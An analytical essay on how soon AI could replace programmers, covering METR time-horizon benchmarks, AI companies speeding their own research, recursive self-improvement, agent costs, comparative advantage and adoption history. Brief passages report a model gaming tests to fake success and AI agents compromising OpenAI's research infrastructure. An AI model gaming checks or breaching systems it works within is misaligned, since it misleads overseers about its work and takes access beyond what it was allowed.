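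Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. He relies partly on METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every result, no task involves working with other people or agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry a severe penalty for mistakes. His conclusion goes too far. The trend implied that AI would handle week-long tasks by late 2026, and it did, so the trend is useful for the part of programming that resembles the tests. But it doesn't show when AI will be able to do the other parts.

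METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. METR's *Notes* also report that, in one test, the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam puts the 80% horizon for real tasks inside OpenAI and Google at minutes rather than hours.

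### Why ease of checking matters

Time horizons can also understate what AI can do. In early 2026 Redwood Research estimated that the 50% horizon was already between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That was around 20 times as long as the horizon on METR's tasks. Redwood had expected a ratio of about four.

The estimate draws on trials with public models. Redwood set up a system in which AI agents directed other agents. It then gave the system one to two hours' worth of written instructions and two software projects that would each take people three to thirty years of work. The system completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on each. In one project it matched or beat parts of a commercial product, but other features were missing or faulty. The code was low quality. On an AI research task where someone had already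 found the easy improvements, the same system made progress worth a few days to a little over a week, because it was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

Checking makes such a difference because the risk of a mistake adds up over many steps. If each step of a project has a 95% chance of being right, 20 steps all succeed only 36% of the time, and 100 steps less than 1% of the time. If a test catches nine out of ten mistakes and the AI redoes the step each time, the chance of finishing without an error rises to about 90% for 20 steps and about 59% for 100. Better tests raise it further. Redwood thinks that an AI that can always notice and repair its mistakes could keep going indefinitely, so each doubling of the horizon on these tasks should be easier than the one before.

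An AI agent asked to rewrite a hospital group's old payroll system in a modern programming language can run both versions on ten years of past payslips. If the results differ, the agent knows something is wrong, so it can work for weeks without help. But if it is asked to add a new on-call pay rule, it has no past payslips to compare its results with. The right answer depends on what the payroll office and the union meant in their agreement, and if the agent misreads that agreement, the tests it writes will contain the same mistake.

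Redwood sorts tasks into those an AI can check for itself as it works, those developers can grade during training but the AI can't easily check on the job, and those that are hard for anyone to check. It thinks AI ability drops most between the first group and the second.

Easy checking no longer helps if the AI tries to pass the test instead of doing what the test is meant to check, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. According to Metavert, METR reviewed the model's runs on METR tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

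Some people expect every kind of task to follow the same accelerating path because, as Todd puts it, an AI with the planning and error-correction skills for tasks of several weeks should be able to handle several months too. A reader of his essay replied that people don't develop like that, since a junior developer who can deliver a large feature in a few weeks isn't ready to plan a project of a million lines of code. METR's tests on judgment suggest that the reader is right about current AI, but they can't rule out that later models will learn judgment by the same methods.

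### What was missing in 2025 and what still is

In May 2025 Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize wrote that AI coding agents needed to be kept "on a very short leash". They cited poor reliability, trouble with long material and overly narrow abilities. They also complained that the simulated workplaces used for training had few of the tools engineers rely on and mostly couldn't support several agents working together.

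Agents can now work together, as Redwood's system did, and on easily checked projects such a system can keep going for months' worth of work. Reliability has improved in that the longest task with an 80% chance of success went from about 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 to about three hours for the Mythos Preview. But this 80% horizon is still roughly four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon, and Metavert sees no sign that the gap is closing.

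The changes that maintainers would have rejected show that Mechanize's harder problem, the lack of automatic grading for qualities such as maintainability, remained in March 2026. Redwood describes the AI's "taste", its ability to make sensible choices when the right one isn't obvious, as quite bad in many fields and slower to improve than its general ability to carry out long tasks. Erdil and colleagues expected that richer training would eventually let AI learn from its successes and failures on the job. METR's tasks can't show whether this has happened, because they are self-contained and nothing an AI learns in one helps with the next.

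The newest evidence on judgment is in the November revision. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But ratings for designing tests, a skill that AI might acquire last, had risen quickly, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year for newer models such as Opus 5.5.

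Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on tasks of this kind will remain hard to establish, because people have to judge each result and may disagree. A hospital might therefore see no sign on a chart that the last gap was about to close. It might find out only when the people who check the AI's work stopped finding anything worth changing.

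## Could AI companies automate their own programming first?

AI companies will probably be the first employers to find that their AI's work no longer needs correcting. They could then stop needing programmers while hospitals and banks are still negotiating contracts to use the same AI.

### Why the lag should be shortest there

An AI company can use a new model as soon as training ends, while everyone else waits for the release. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October 2026. All three were still unreleased in early November, but Anthropic's staff were already using unreleased models like these in their research.

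The staff also know better than any customer where a model tends to fail, and they can report failures directly to the people training the next one. They have far more computing power too. In Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford guesses that AI companies run their own models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. An AI company also has no outside customer to persuade when it hands its own code to an agent, and if the agent breaks something, the company itself suffers the damage.

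Distrust can still slow AI companies down. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company discovered in July that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. In August, it tightened security after early evidence that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, and the number of chips working on that class of model fell by another 59% in a week. Researchers moved most of that computing power to other models. The delay lasted weeks, whereas a bank's might last years.

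### Recursive self-improvement

An agent that writes code for an AI company helps build its own successor. If the successor is a better programmer, the version after that arrives sooner. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement (RSI), and use the term both for AI that speeds up human researchers and for AI that develops the next model with no people involved.

How far the process could go depends on whether improvements get harder to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next generation of AI takes 12 months to develop and that each generation doubles the speed of the work. Later generations would take six months, then three, then six weeks, and any number of them would fit into two years. But if each generation also took twice as much work as the last, every one would still take 12 months.

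The fast case worries people who study catastrophic risk because dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives this as the reason for measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. Automating programming matters more here than automating other office work, such as accountancy, because it could speed up the development of better AI.

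OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028. It says that it has already built an automated "research intern", an earlier goal, that can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days, but that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, at the same time called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

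Outsiders could easily miss the early stages. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR saw the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but concluded that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. This conclusion became public on 5 November, 16 weeks after the July date.

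### What OpenAI's agents can do alone

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how well agents do the real work of an AI company. For its September report, it used an AI system to review researchers' sessions with coding agents and judge whether each task succeeded. It left out tasks with no clear outcome and grouped the rest by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a researcher had stepped in at least once.

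A follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026), estimated how often agents succeed without any help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Success depended heavily on the kind of work, as the figures in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) show:

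| Work given to OpenAI's agents | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving systems | 25% |

The two lowest rates are for software engineering. An agent monitoring a training run mostly has to notice when a metric looks wrong, whereas inference code has to run quickly and correctly across many chips. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives a similar order for broader phases of research, with rates of 69% for communicating results, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

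Agents do much better at engineering when a computer can score the result. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and the Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. By Anthropic's count, Claude succeeded on 76% of the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. This rate isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's much lower ones, because Anthropic sorts tasks by difficulty and vagueness, while OpenAI sorts them by how long they would take a person.

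OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. These changes could bias the success rate in either direction. It rises when researchers learn what agents are good at and hand over more of that work, and falls when they trust agents more and try them on harder problems.

### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

OpenAI's researchers rely on agents far more than they did in the spring. The agents' daily work per researcher rose from about half an eight-hour workday in May to 5.7 workdays by October. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers had run at least four agents at once, and over a tenth had run at least 16.

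At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher used about $1,500 of AI a day in September and $2,400 in October. The heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 a day. Over 260 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $624,000, several times what most programmers earn. Running its own models costs OpenAI less than that, but few other employers could afford to spend that much on each programmer.

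OpenAI asked 101 members of its research division what they would give up for three months to keep the best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If losing four people would hurt a team of ten as much as losing its agents, then six people with agents get about as much done as ten without them, which makes each person about 1.7 times as productive.

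The question resembles the test for the Automated Coder milestone, which a company passes when it would rather lose all its software engineers than its AI. Passing would correspond to an answer of 100% of the engineers. In another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having help from a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. So agents seem to be worth more than one engineer's help, but less than half the team. All these answers are guesses about situations the researchers have never been in.

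### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR tried to find out at Anthropic whether AI models are improving faster, which spending and success rates don't show. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They examined benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague reviewed that person's work.

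METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks. Todd guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on advanced mathematics. If he is right, Anthropic's version would be the better guide to programming.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models have climbed this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only statistical uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

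The estimate falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from every developer. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated what its models could do, making the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, thinks that much of the acceleration visible in public models was Anthropic catching up with the leaders. METR lists an unusually slow start between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons its figure could be too high. But it also says that growth on the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

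Readers can't settle these questions because Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential from METR's report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that saying exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster (quoted in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

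Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible, given that OpenAI has published so much. But OpenAI did its own measurements and chose what to publish, while METR saw Anthropic's private data and reached its own conclusions. Neither company has yet let outsiders examine the evidence and publish it.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration but called that figure substantially uncertain. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thought other factors played a large part in late 2025. For instance, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Developers train these models to work through a problem before answering, and a better training method can speed up progress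 whether people or AI invent it.

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In October, those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the figures came from informal polls on the office chat system, and that METR treated them as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and wording, and cited its own research on how badly people estimate such gains.

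Counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much code as they used to, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity.

A simple formula helps show how large the gain would have to be. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt models the pace of software progress as proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for research. He compares the benefit of AI to a speed-up in which employees without AI get several hours of work done in each hour, in meetings as well as in code. He thought it very unlikely that AI was already worth a fourfold speed-up of this kind.

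If computing power stays the same, labour has to rise about 3.5-fold to double the pace, because 3.5^0.55 is about 2. If AI multiplied all of Anthropic's research labour by 12, the pace would nearly quadruple. METR's figure is about half that, which suggests that the employees' estimates hold for some of their tasks but not all their work.

However, computing power for research also grew. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. If labour and research compute both double, the pace of progress doubles too, but doubling labour alone would raise it by only 46%. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, since a company can spend much more on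 experiments without increasing the compute used to train its final models any faster.

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano similarly found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they left open how much of the gain came from AI.

The effects of spending and AI are hard to separate. When an OpenAI researcher's use of agents rises from $1,500 to $2,400 a day, the company is both spending more on research and using more AI in it, so an economist could credit the result to either. Tadepalli's extra experiments are similarly hard to classify, because the company might not have bought the computing power if AI had not given its researchers more ideas to test. METR's 80% and the economists' finding could both be roughly right if METR and the economists count different things as contributions from AI.

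If better AI causes the acceleration by itself, the result is recursive self-improvement, in which each new model speeds up the development of the next. But if the acceleration also needs rapidly growing budgets, it will slow down when companies can no longer raise them. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident.

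The effect appears smaller in OpenAI's own numbers. On its version of the Epoch index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. But most of the growth in OpenAI's agent use came after May 2026, and a model takes months to develop, so much of any effect would not show up yet.

### Why real tasks look so much shorter

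Naam makes the strongest case that all this progress leaves AI far from doing the work alone. He used OpenAI's figures, and similar ones that Google published with its Gemini Argon model, to calculate the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time inside each company. It was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

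He took the 80% time horizons the best models would have if METR's benchmark had kept its past relationship with the Epoch index. Those were 33 times as long as OpenAI's actual horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or the original *AI 2027* scenario implied.

Some of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks. Its human testers do not know the project, and Naam accepts that an expert who does might be up to ten times faster. Another part arises because Naam compares real work with an extrapolated horizon that nobody measured. He puts the longest 80% horizon that METR had measured by the spring, the Mythos Preview's, at four hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Metavert's figure of about three hours would reduce the ratio to 12. A tenfold difference in timing would account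 for most of either gap.

OpenAI's figures also help to explain why Naam sees stagnation where others see rapid growth. METR's curve for success against task length, fitted to OpenAI's two success rates for March and then to the two for October, gives these rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task with 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
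| Length of task with 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are only approximate, because the calculation places each group of tasks at the middle of its range and the figures lie well outside the lengths that OpenAI's two groups cover. Still, the October result agrees with Naam's 16 minutes. Agents got much better at long tasks over the seven months but hardly more reliable at short ones.

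These findings mostly measure different things. METR's 1.9 measures how fast scores rise on tasks that a computer can mark. OpenAI's 46% measures how often an agent finishes a real task of a few hours by itself, and Naam's 16 minutes measures how short a task has to be before a researcher can nearly stop worrying about it. A researcher with eight agents can gain a great deal from tools that fail half the time if she can spot the failures and they do little harm, but the same evidence doesn't justify replacing her. Naam's figures are therefore a good argument against full automation at AI companies in 2026, but a much weaker argument against METR's claim that AI is speeding them up.

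A milder form of recursive self-improvement only requires AI to make researchers more productive. If one model makes them twice as productive and the next makes them three times as productive, progress accelerates even if they all keep their jobs.

### What people still contribute

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Employees told METR that AI mainly helps people do the research, though they also described "signs of life" suggesting that more independent contributions might come soon.

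OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with all the ideas and AI with helping to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the researchers in charge of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers responsible for later training and for safety monitoring still credited every idea to people.

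Choosing ideas is research rather than programming, so an AI company could in principle stop needing programmers while still employing people to think of experiments. OpenAI's success rates show that it hasn't reached that point either, since agents fail at three-quarters of their inference coding tasks. Its researchers also say that agents are worse than people at judging code quality, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to fix.

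AI agents have already replaced some programming support at OpenAI. Several teams there used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting. One team stopped holding office hours and now spends the time improving its systems.

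## Is there enough computing power to replace every programmer?

Copying a trained model is easy, but running a thousand copies at once takes roughly a thousand times the computing power of running one. The number of AI programmers therefore depends on how much computing power the world has for running AI models, how much each AI programmer uses, and what other buyers would pay for that computing power. One rough test is to estimate the cost of having AI do every programmer's job at today's prices and compare it with what the world now spends on AI.

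### A bill for 30 million programmers

Nobody knows exactly how many programmers there are. SlashData's *There are 47.2 million developers in the world* (2025) estimates that there are 36.5 million professional developers, but its definition includes anyone involved in a software project. JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem Data Playground* gives 20.8 million for the same year, counting only employed specialists but including testers and database administrators. Evans Data's *Global Developer Growth and AI Adoption* gives 27 million. A figure of 30 million is a fair compromise.

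In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Suppose that every programmer's job needed that much for 250 working days a year, or alternatively that it needed only $100 a day:

- 30 million × $2,400 × 250 = $18 trillion a year
- 30 million × $100 × 250 = $0.75 trillion a year

The lower rate is $25,000 a year per job, well below a programmer's pay in a rich country but above what many programmers earn in poorer ones. The total depends much less on the headcount than on the daily rate. JetBrains' count would give $12.5 trillion a year at the higher rate and $0.52 trillion at the lower, and SlashData's would give $21.9 trillion and $0.91 trillion.

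Both bills are far larger than the leading AI companies' revenue. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026) puts OpenAI's at about $50 billion. The total of $131 billion is approximate because the two companies count some sales differently, and it covers every use of their models, not just programming. The higher bill is nearly 140 times that total, and the lower one is nearly six times.

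Spending on data centres gives a sense of scale, though it isn't directly comparable with these bills, because a chip bought this year will still be working in a few years. Business Standard's *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the world will spend $1.56 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2026, including $528 billion on AI servers. The $0.75 trillion bill is about half of the 2026 total, and the $18 trillion bill is more than seven times the $2.4 trillion forecast for 2027.

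Revenue is growing fast enough that the lower bill may soon be affordable. In *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), Josh You and Lynette Bye calculated that the two companies' combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's growth has since slowed to around 47% a quarter. If both companies grew at that slower pace, they would reach $0.75 trillion in about 14 months and $18 trillion in a little over three years. The second date is hard to believe, since no company has ever come near that much revenue and Gartner expects infrastructure spending to grow by only 53% in all of 2027.

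### List prices, real costs and real jobs

The calculation uses the prices OpenAI charges customers, which are higher than what the company spends to run the models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*, OpenAI has cut the cost of serving its models by 20% with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of those models. OpenAI's first chip of its own, Jalapeño, produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt at its peak as the commercial systems it was tested against.

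Lower running costs need not make AI programmers cheaper, however. While chips are scarce, an owner who uses one to write payroll software gives up what it would have earned in its next-best use. When security rules restricted work on Astra in August, OpenAI found that other models were using about 85% of the freed computing power within a week.

Infobae gives a figure of 5.7 agent workdays for each researcher's day, so the $2,400 works out to about $420 per agent workday. That is probably too low, because $2,400 is a median and the heaviest tenth of researchers use at least $23,000 each. Average spending must be at least $3,260 a day, or about $570 per agent workday. If one agent workday could replace one programmer's day, replacing every programmer would cost a little over $4 trillion a year.

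But an agent workday can't yet replace a programmer's day, because the researchers still steer the agents and catch their mistakes. An AI that also did the steering and checking might use much more computing power. On the other hand, maintaining a hospital's payroll system might need much less than frontier AI research does.

The daily figure also changes so quickly that the estimate depends mostly on the date of the calculation. On the OpenAI chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, the median researcher used about $50 a day in April, $150 in June and $600 by late August. At April's rate, the annual bill for 30 million programmers would have been $375 billion. Luke Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values the agents' work at list prices, as OpenAI does. Use rose 48-fold between April and October because researchers found more things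 to do with agents, not because programming became harder. The $2,400 therefore shows how much AI people will use when their employer owns the models, but it is weak evidence of the minimum the job requires. The $18 trillion is better read as a high estimate than as a forecast.

### How fast the price falls

The price of having AI do a given piece of work has dropped quickly. Going from $2,400 a day to $100 is a 24-fold fall, which would take 12 × ln 24 / ln f months if prices fell by a factor of f each year.

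The most useful measurement is in *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which uses current and past prices for running benchmarks. It found that the price of a given score falls about five- to tenfold a year, including on software engineering. Epoch AI had earlier found a much wider range on six benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning. The LessWrong post *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* found that costs on one benchmark of hard coding problems halved every 1.0 to 2.4 months, depending on how the line was fitted. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, looked instead at the price per token within each class of model.

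| Measurement | Rate of fall | Time for a 24-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, price of a given score | 5 to 10 times a year | 17 to 24 months |
| Epoch AI, slowest case | 9 times a year | 17 months |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions | 40 times a year | 10 months |
| Epoch AI, fastest case | 900 times a year | 6 months |
| LessWrong post, hard coding problems | halves every 1.0 to 2.4 months | 5 to 11 months |
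| Du, cheapest class of model, price per token | halves every 1.10 years | 5 years |
| Du, middle class of model, price per token | halves every 1.55 years | 7 years |

Du's figures show a much slower fall because they leave out improvements in what a token can do. A cheap model in 2026 may cost half as much per token as one from 2025 and also solve problems that the older one couldn't. Employers care about the finished work, so the other rows matter more. Epoch AI doubts that the fastest falls it found will last, and the coding post covers a short period. The best estimate seems to be that the cost will take about a year and a half to two years to fall from $18 trillion to $0.75 trillion. It could take longer for difficult work. *The Price of Progress* cites a study in which the cost of solving problems from a standard mathematics test fell 24.5-fold a year, while the cost on a harder contest,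 the AIME, fell only 3.2-fold.

Some employers could switch to AI before its price falls to $100 a day. Suppose the first AI able to do a programmer's whole job uses $2,400 of computing power a day. A programmer who costs her employer $150,000 a year costs $600 a working day, so the AI's price would have to fall fourfold to match her, which would take seven to ten months at Gundlach and colleagues' rates. Matching a programmer who costs $25,000 a year, or $100 a working day, would take the full 17 to 24 months. Price alone would therefore spread the change over a year or two, starting in the richest countries. If the first such AI used only $500 of computing power a day, it would be cheaper than the $150,000 programmer from the start.

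So far, customers' bills have not fallen along with prices, because customers move on to newer models. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) found that business users sent 3.5 times as many requests to the company's most advanced models in late November as in April, but only 1.4 times as many requests overall. The first AI that can do a programmer's whole job will almost certainly be one of the newest models, and Du found no clear downward trend in the prices of flagship models.

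### Work that people keep although AI is better at it

Redwood Research thought there might be enough computing power for AI to do a little over a quarter of America's remote-capable jobs. Programmers hold only a small share of those jobs, so AI could replace all of them. But the owners of the computing power may use it for something else if someone offers more.

The relevant idea is comparative advantage, from trade theory. A country can gain by importing something it makes better than the exporter does, because its workers produce more value doing something else.

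Suppose, with invented numbers, that the computing power for one AI worker can produce either four payroll changes or $4,000 worth of drug research a day. The hospital group's programmer produces one payroll change a day and can't do drug research. Each payroll change the AI makes costs the owner of the chips $1,000 in lost research. The programmer is therefore cheaper for the hospital if she is paid less than $1,000 a day, even though the AI is four times as fast.

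In general, a human programmer can earn at most r × h / a per day, where r is what the computing power for one AI worker could earn per day in other uses, h is the amount of work the programmer does in a day, and a is the amount the AI worker does in a day.

People would keep the tasks on which the AI's lead is smallest. Suppose a day of the AI's work costs $4,000, and the AI is four times as fast as a programmer at writing changes but only twice as fast at judging whether they are ready. She could charge up to $1,000 a day for writing or $2,000 for judging before the AI became cheaper, so she would leave the writing to the AI. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that any programming will be left for people. If the AI's lead over her were smaller in nursing or teaching, she might earn more by leaving software.

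### When the protection ends

Now suppose the world builds many more chips. The best drug projects soon have all the computing power they can use, and another AI worker would add only $400 a day to research. Having an AI make a payroll change now costs $100 in lost research, so the programmer can earn at most $100 a day. AI replaces her when this limit falls below the least she would accept, whether because another job pays more or because she can't live on it. This happens sooner if the AI has to explain the work to her and correct her mistakes, since that uses computing power she was supposed to save.

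Two LessWrong posts disagree about how reassuring this is. *AGI will not make labor worthless* uses comparative advantage to argue that people's work will keep its value. *On comparative advantage and AGI* replies that people still keep horses, mostly for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car, and that the theory doesn't guarantee enough jobs or a decent wage. The reply is correct, because the theory shows only that a person's work is worth buying at some price, and that price can be lower than the cost of food and rent.

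Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives a reason to expect very low wages. The world's supply of computing power routinely doubles every few years, while doubling America's railways would be an enormous task. If AI workers multiply much faster than the buildings, machines and transport that make workers productive, each additional worker adds less and wages fall for everyone. This version of the argument is imprecise, by the essay's own account. Korinek and Suh's *AGI Scenarios* similarly finds that shortages of resources in fixed supply may deepen the fall in wages. So while a shortage of chips protects programmers, a shortage of land or minerals can hurt them, because they have to compete with AI for those resources.

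While a shortage of computing power protects programmers' jobs, it also ties their pay to the price of computing power, as Restrepo found for wages in general. If an AI first matched a programmer's cost at $600 a day and its price then fell five- to tenfold in a year, she could charge at most $60 to $120 a day by the end of it. She might keep her job, but most people in her position would look for other work.

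The limit would fall more slowly if AI improved at everything at once. If each chip could do ten times as much payroll work and ten times as much drug research, and the extra research were just as valuable, a payroll change would still cost $1,000 of lost research, so the programmer would be no worse off. How long she is protected depends on how long people keep finding valuable uses for computing power as fast as the supply grows.

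Computing power is a constraint at the moment. Gartner says that demand for running models is growing faster than it anticipated. New capacity also takes years to build and pay for. Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion, nearly all of it to computing, and EconoTimes reports that only about half is due by the end of 2030.

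## How quickly would other organisations hand over their software work?

Programming can be fully automated within months of human-level AI only if almost all organisations, including banks, hospitals and tax offices, hand over their software work quickly. Even if computing power were plentiful and cheap, a hospital group would still have to decide to trust AI with its payroll system.

### AI as a normal technology

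Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They predicted that AI would transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of and that it will spread only as fast as people and institutions change, not that it is unimportant.

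Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the spread of AI into four stages. Inventors develop better methods, such as language models. Companies build products from those methods, and other firms decide whether to adopt the products. Finally, firms, professions and laws change to make good use of them. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly, in the interview *Is AI a "Normal Technology"?*, that this last stage takes the most time. A better model directly speeds up only the first stage.

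Some improvements also have to wait for real-world use. *Lab vs. Life*, a review of the 2025 essay, compares the chess program AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's cars still couldn't drive on freeways or in snow after about 20 years of development, because they had to learn from trials on real roads. Programming involves both kinds of learning, since an AI can practise writing code against automatic tests but can't learn in a laboratory what one hospital's payroll office means by "on call".

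Electrification is the usual example of a technology that took decades to adopt. Edison introduced his light bulb in 1879, and generating stations opened in New York and London in 1881. According to the economic historian Paul David (1990), electricity still supplied only around 5% of the mechanical power in factories in about 1900, and it took roughly two more decades to reach half.

Factory owners were slow to switch to electricity because their buildings suited steam. One large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners stacked the floors around it, according to a column on History News Network. Replacing the steam engine with one big electric motor changed little. The large gains came when engineers put a motor on each machine and rearranged the factory to suit the work. Devine (1983) found that output per hour worked in American manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before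 1919 and by 3.1% a year afterwards.

History shows that firms can own a very useful technology for decades before they learn to organise around it. A company that gives its programmers coding agents but keeps its old meetings, approvals and release dates is rather like a factory that uses an electric motor to turn its old shafts.

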